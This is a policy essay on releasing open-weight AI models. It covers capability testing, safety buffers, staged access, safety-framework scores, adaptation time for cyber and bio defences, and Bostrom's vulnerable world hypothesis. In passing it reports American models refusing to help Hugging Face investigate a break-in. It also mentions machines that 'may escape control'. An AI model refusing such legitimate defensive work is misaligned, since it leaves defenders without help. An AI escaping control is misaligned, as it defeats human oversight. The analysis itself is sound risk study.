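Outsiders will add scaffolds to an open-weight model and train it further, so the developer has to do both in its tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer also has to test the exact version it publishes. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks before publishing the weights in October, and the model's scores in coding and cyber defence rose (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Any hacking tests run before that extra training would have been out of date.

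A developer also needs a safety buffer between the highest score it measures and the score it considers dangerous, because later methods may work better than the ones used in the test. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous to publish if it scores 50% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so it would have passed. But 59 days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54% after further training. To allow for another gain of 30 points, the developer would have to withhold any model that scored above 20%, including GLM-5.2.

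A buffer that large rules out releasing many models that would be harmless at release and might remain so. In OpenAI's worst-case tests, further training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking, so a 30-point buffer would have been far too cautious for that model. Nobody can yet predict which case a new model will resemble. The developer of a closed model can use a smaller buffer, because it can retest the model when a better scaffold appears and restrict it if necessary.

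Staged access lets a developer learn from real users while it can still change its plans. The developer might give the model first to selected testers, then to paying customers, and publish the weights last. The early users should reach the model through the developer's servers, because weights shared with them could leak. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model on request, and someone posted them online within a week.

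A trial is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If one user in 10,000 would discover a dangerous use that the developer had missed, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a user. GLM-5.3's page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. If each download came from a different user, about 41 of them would discover the dangerous use.

### How well safety frameworks allow for later improvements

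Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows the criteria most relevant to improvements after release.

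| What the framework should cover | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| How post-training enhancements affect test results | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | 7 of 12 |
| How often the company will test again | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Changes outside the company, such as cheaper ways to bring out a model's abilities | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta, Cohere) | 9 of 12 |

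Anthropic got its 50% for considering widely accessible enhancements when judging a model's capabilities. Microsoft commits to retesting models at least every six months, partly to see what better fine-tuning and tools have added. Retesting an open-weight model can warn people but cannot undo the release. A test every six months could also easily have missed the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful than its score suggests. Some companies may also have revised their frameworks since December 2025. The absence of Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek is a bigger gap. They made several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 but were not among the twelve companies that had published a framework.

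### The adaptation buffer

Toner agrees that AI may soon help attackers cause mass harm, and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but rejects the idea that governments should try to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed doing so in a 2025 paper, by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner objects that this aims at a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. The nuclear equivalent would be a bomb that needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

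Toner proposes that governments and companies build defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying open release. Toner's argument therefore supports restraint by the leading developers, even though it rejects permanent control.

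Bernardi and colleagues divide harm from AI into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Restraint and compute limits act on the first two steps, while adaptive defences act on the other three. In an attack on a power grid, for example, international justice agreements might deter the attacker, better cyber defences might stop the intrusion, and spare equipment might help restore power sooner.

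The effects of measures at different stages of an attack multiply. If deterrence halved the number of attempts, better security halved the share that succeeded, and faster repair halved the damage from each success, total damage would fall by seven eighths. The number of capable attackers would have to grow eightfold to cancel this out.

Adaptation does not make restrictions unnecessary. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on access to some capabilities to become more necessary as models improve. Anderljung is also the senior author of the paper on adaptation. Toner warns that defenders may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. Toner's argument also covers only misuse by people. Societies have long dealt with criminals who use new tools, but they have no experience with machines that are smarter than their operators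 and may escape control.

The buffer can also disappear. It usually exists because open-weight models trail closed ones, but a new scaffold or training method can improve models that are already public. Toner mentions this possibility. Stanislav Fort's scanner for software flaws is a mild example, because once its method was public, anyone could apply it to weights they already had.

### What fits into four to seven months?

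The lag in hacking ability that AISI measured gives defenders about 120 to 210 days, if they can use a closed model from the day it appears. The table compares this with how long various defences take.

| Task | Realistic time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw in a browser and send out the update | About 3 weeks | Yes |
| Patch a flaw in an open-source project within the usual 90 days | 3 months | Yes, with 1 to 4 months to spare |
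| Install the patch on factory equipment that stops for maintenance once a year | Up to a year | Often not |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine against a new virus | Nearly 11 months for Covid-19 | No |
| Vaccinate half the world | Nearly 2 years for Covid-19 | No |

The first two rows cover a single flaw, but defenders have thousands to fix. Fixing the 4,866 still open in Anthropic's ledger in November would take 23 to 41 fixes a day, but the ledger had recorded only about one a day since April. Better-staffed projects can work much faster. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Seven months is therefore long enough for well-staffed projects, and funding maintainers might help the others more than a longer delay would.

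Users then have to install these patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of updates. By 1 December the NCSC wanted them to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Disconnecting a system is slow and inconvenient, but it prevents attackers from reaching that system over the internet, however good their model is.

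No government can develop a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to develop a new vaccine to 100 days, but those 100 days would start only once scientists had identified the pathogen. In four to seven months a government could buy masks and expand disease monitoring, but building vaccine factories or developing drugs that work against many viruses would take years.

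However, the warning may come earlier in biology. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to reach about that level, in June 2026, governments had more than a year to prepare. That is much longer than the lag between models, but still too short for the slowest projects.

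### Do open models help defenders more?

Open models are useful to defenders, who can use them without anyone's permission. A hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient data to another company, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Trusted-access programmes such as Project Glasswing reach a few hundred organisations, but many thousands have networks to protect.

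AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes three uses for defenders: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Strengthening systems in advance gives defenders their best long-term advantage, because a company can find and fix flaws in its own code before attackers have a chance to use them. If both sides have equally good models, software checked this way before release could eventually become harder to attack than it is today.

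Attackers benefit sooner than defenders because they need only one working flaw in one target, while defenders have to find the flaw, repair it and install the repair on every machine. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into exploits. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and few organisations install updates that quickly.

Early evidence from real attacks also suggests that attackers have the advantage. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the number of flaws being found. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of automated hacking frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models,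 so keeping weights closed would not have removed every cheap source.

The same report gives defenders some hope. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Organisations that already had basic security measures in place had a good chance of stopping them. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will go to the side that is stronger in areas where AI is weaker, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders.

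An open model is probably a net benefit to a well-staffed software company and a net harm to a small hospital that is slow to patch its software. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a patch.

### A capability with no affordable defence

Adaptation works only if a practical defence exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if one did not. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

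"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets out the hypothesis that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably cooperate to solve global problems. A few people would also cause mass death if they could.

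Suppose a million people could each build a weapon that devastates civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 63%. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster to about 1%, but the chance over ten years would still be nearly 10%. If only 10,000 people could build the weapon, the yearly chance would be about 1% before the police did anything. Open weights matter because they can raise the number of people with such a capability from thousands to millions.

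Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but doubts that either would be enough in general. His stronger remedies are highly effective preventive policing and global governance. In the extreme version of this policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones so that officials could intervene before an attack. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now and accepts that a tyrant could misuse it.

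The most serious objection to such surveillance is that a government able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove, which might be as permanent a disaster as the one the surveillance was meant to prevent. The surveillance might also fail because, as in Toner's uranium comparison, officials would have to watch more people more closely as the weapon became easier to make.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* offers evidence of how hard it would be to contain released models. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium. Officials trying to control downloaded models would have nothing comparable to monitor.

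Nobody has shown that any current model is a black ball. Biology comes closest, but an attacker still needs materials and practical skill. Software flaws have defences, although many organisations are slow to use them. Proving that a capability has no affordable defence is also hard, because somebody may invent one later. This uncertainty supports keeping the weights of a suspect model closed while people look for a defence. Doing so is far less burdensome than monitoring everyone after release, but it works only if every developer with a comparable model does the same.
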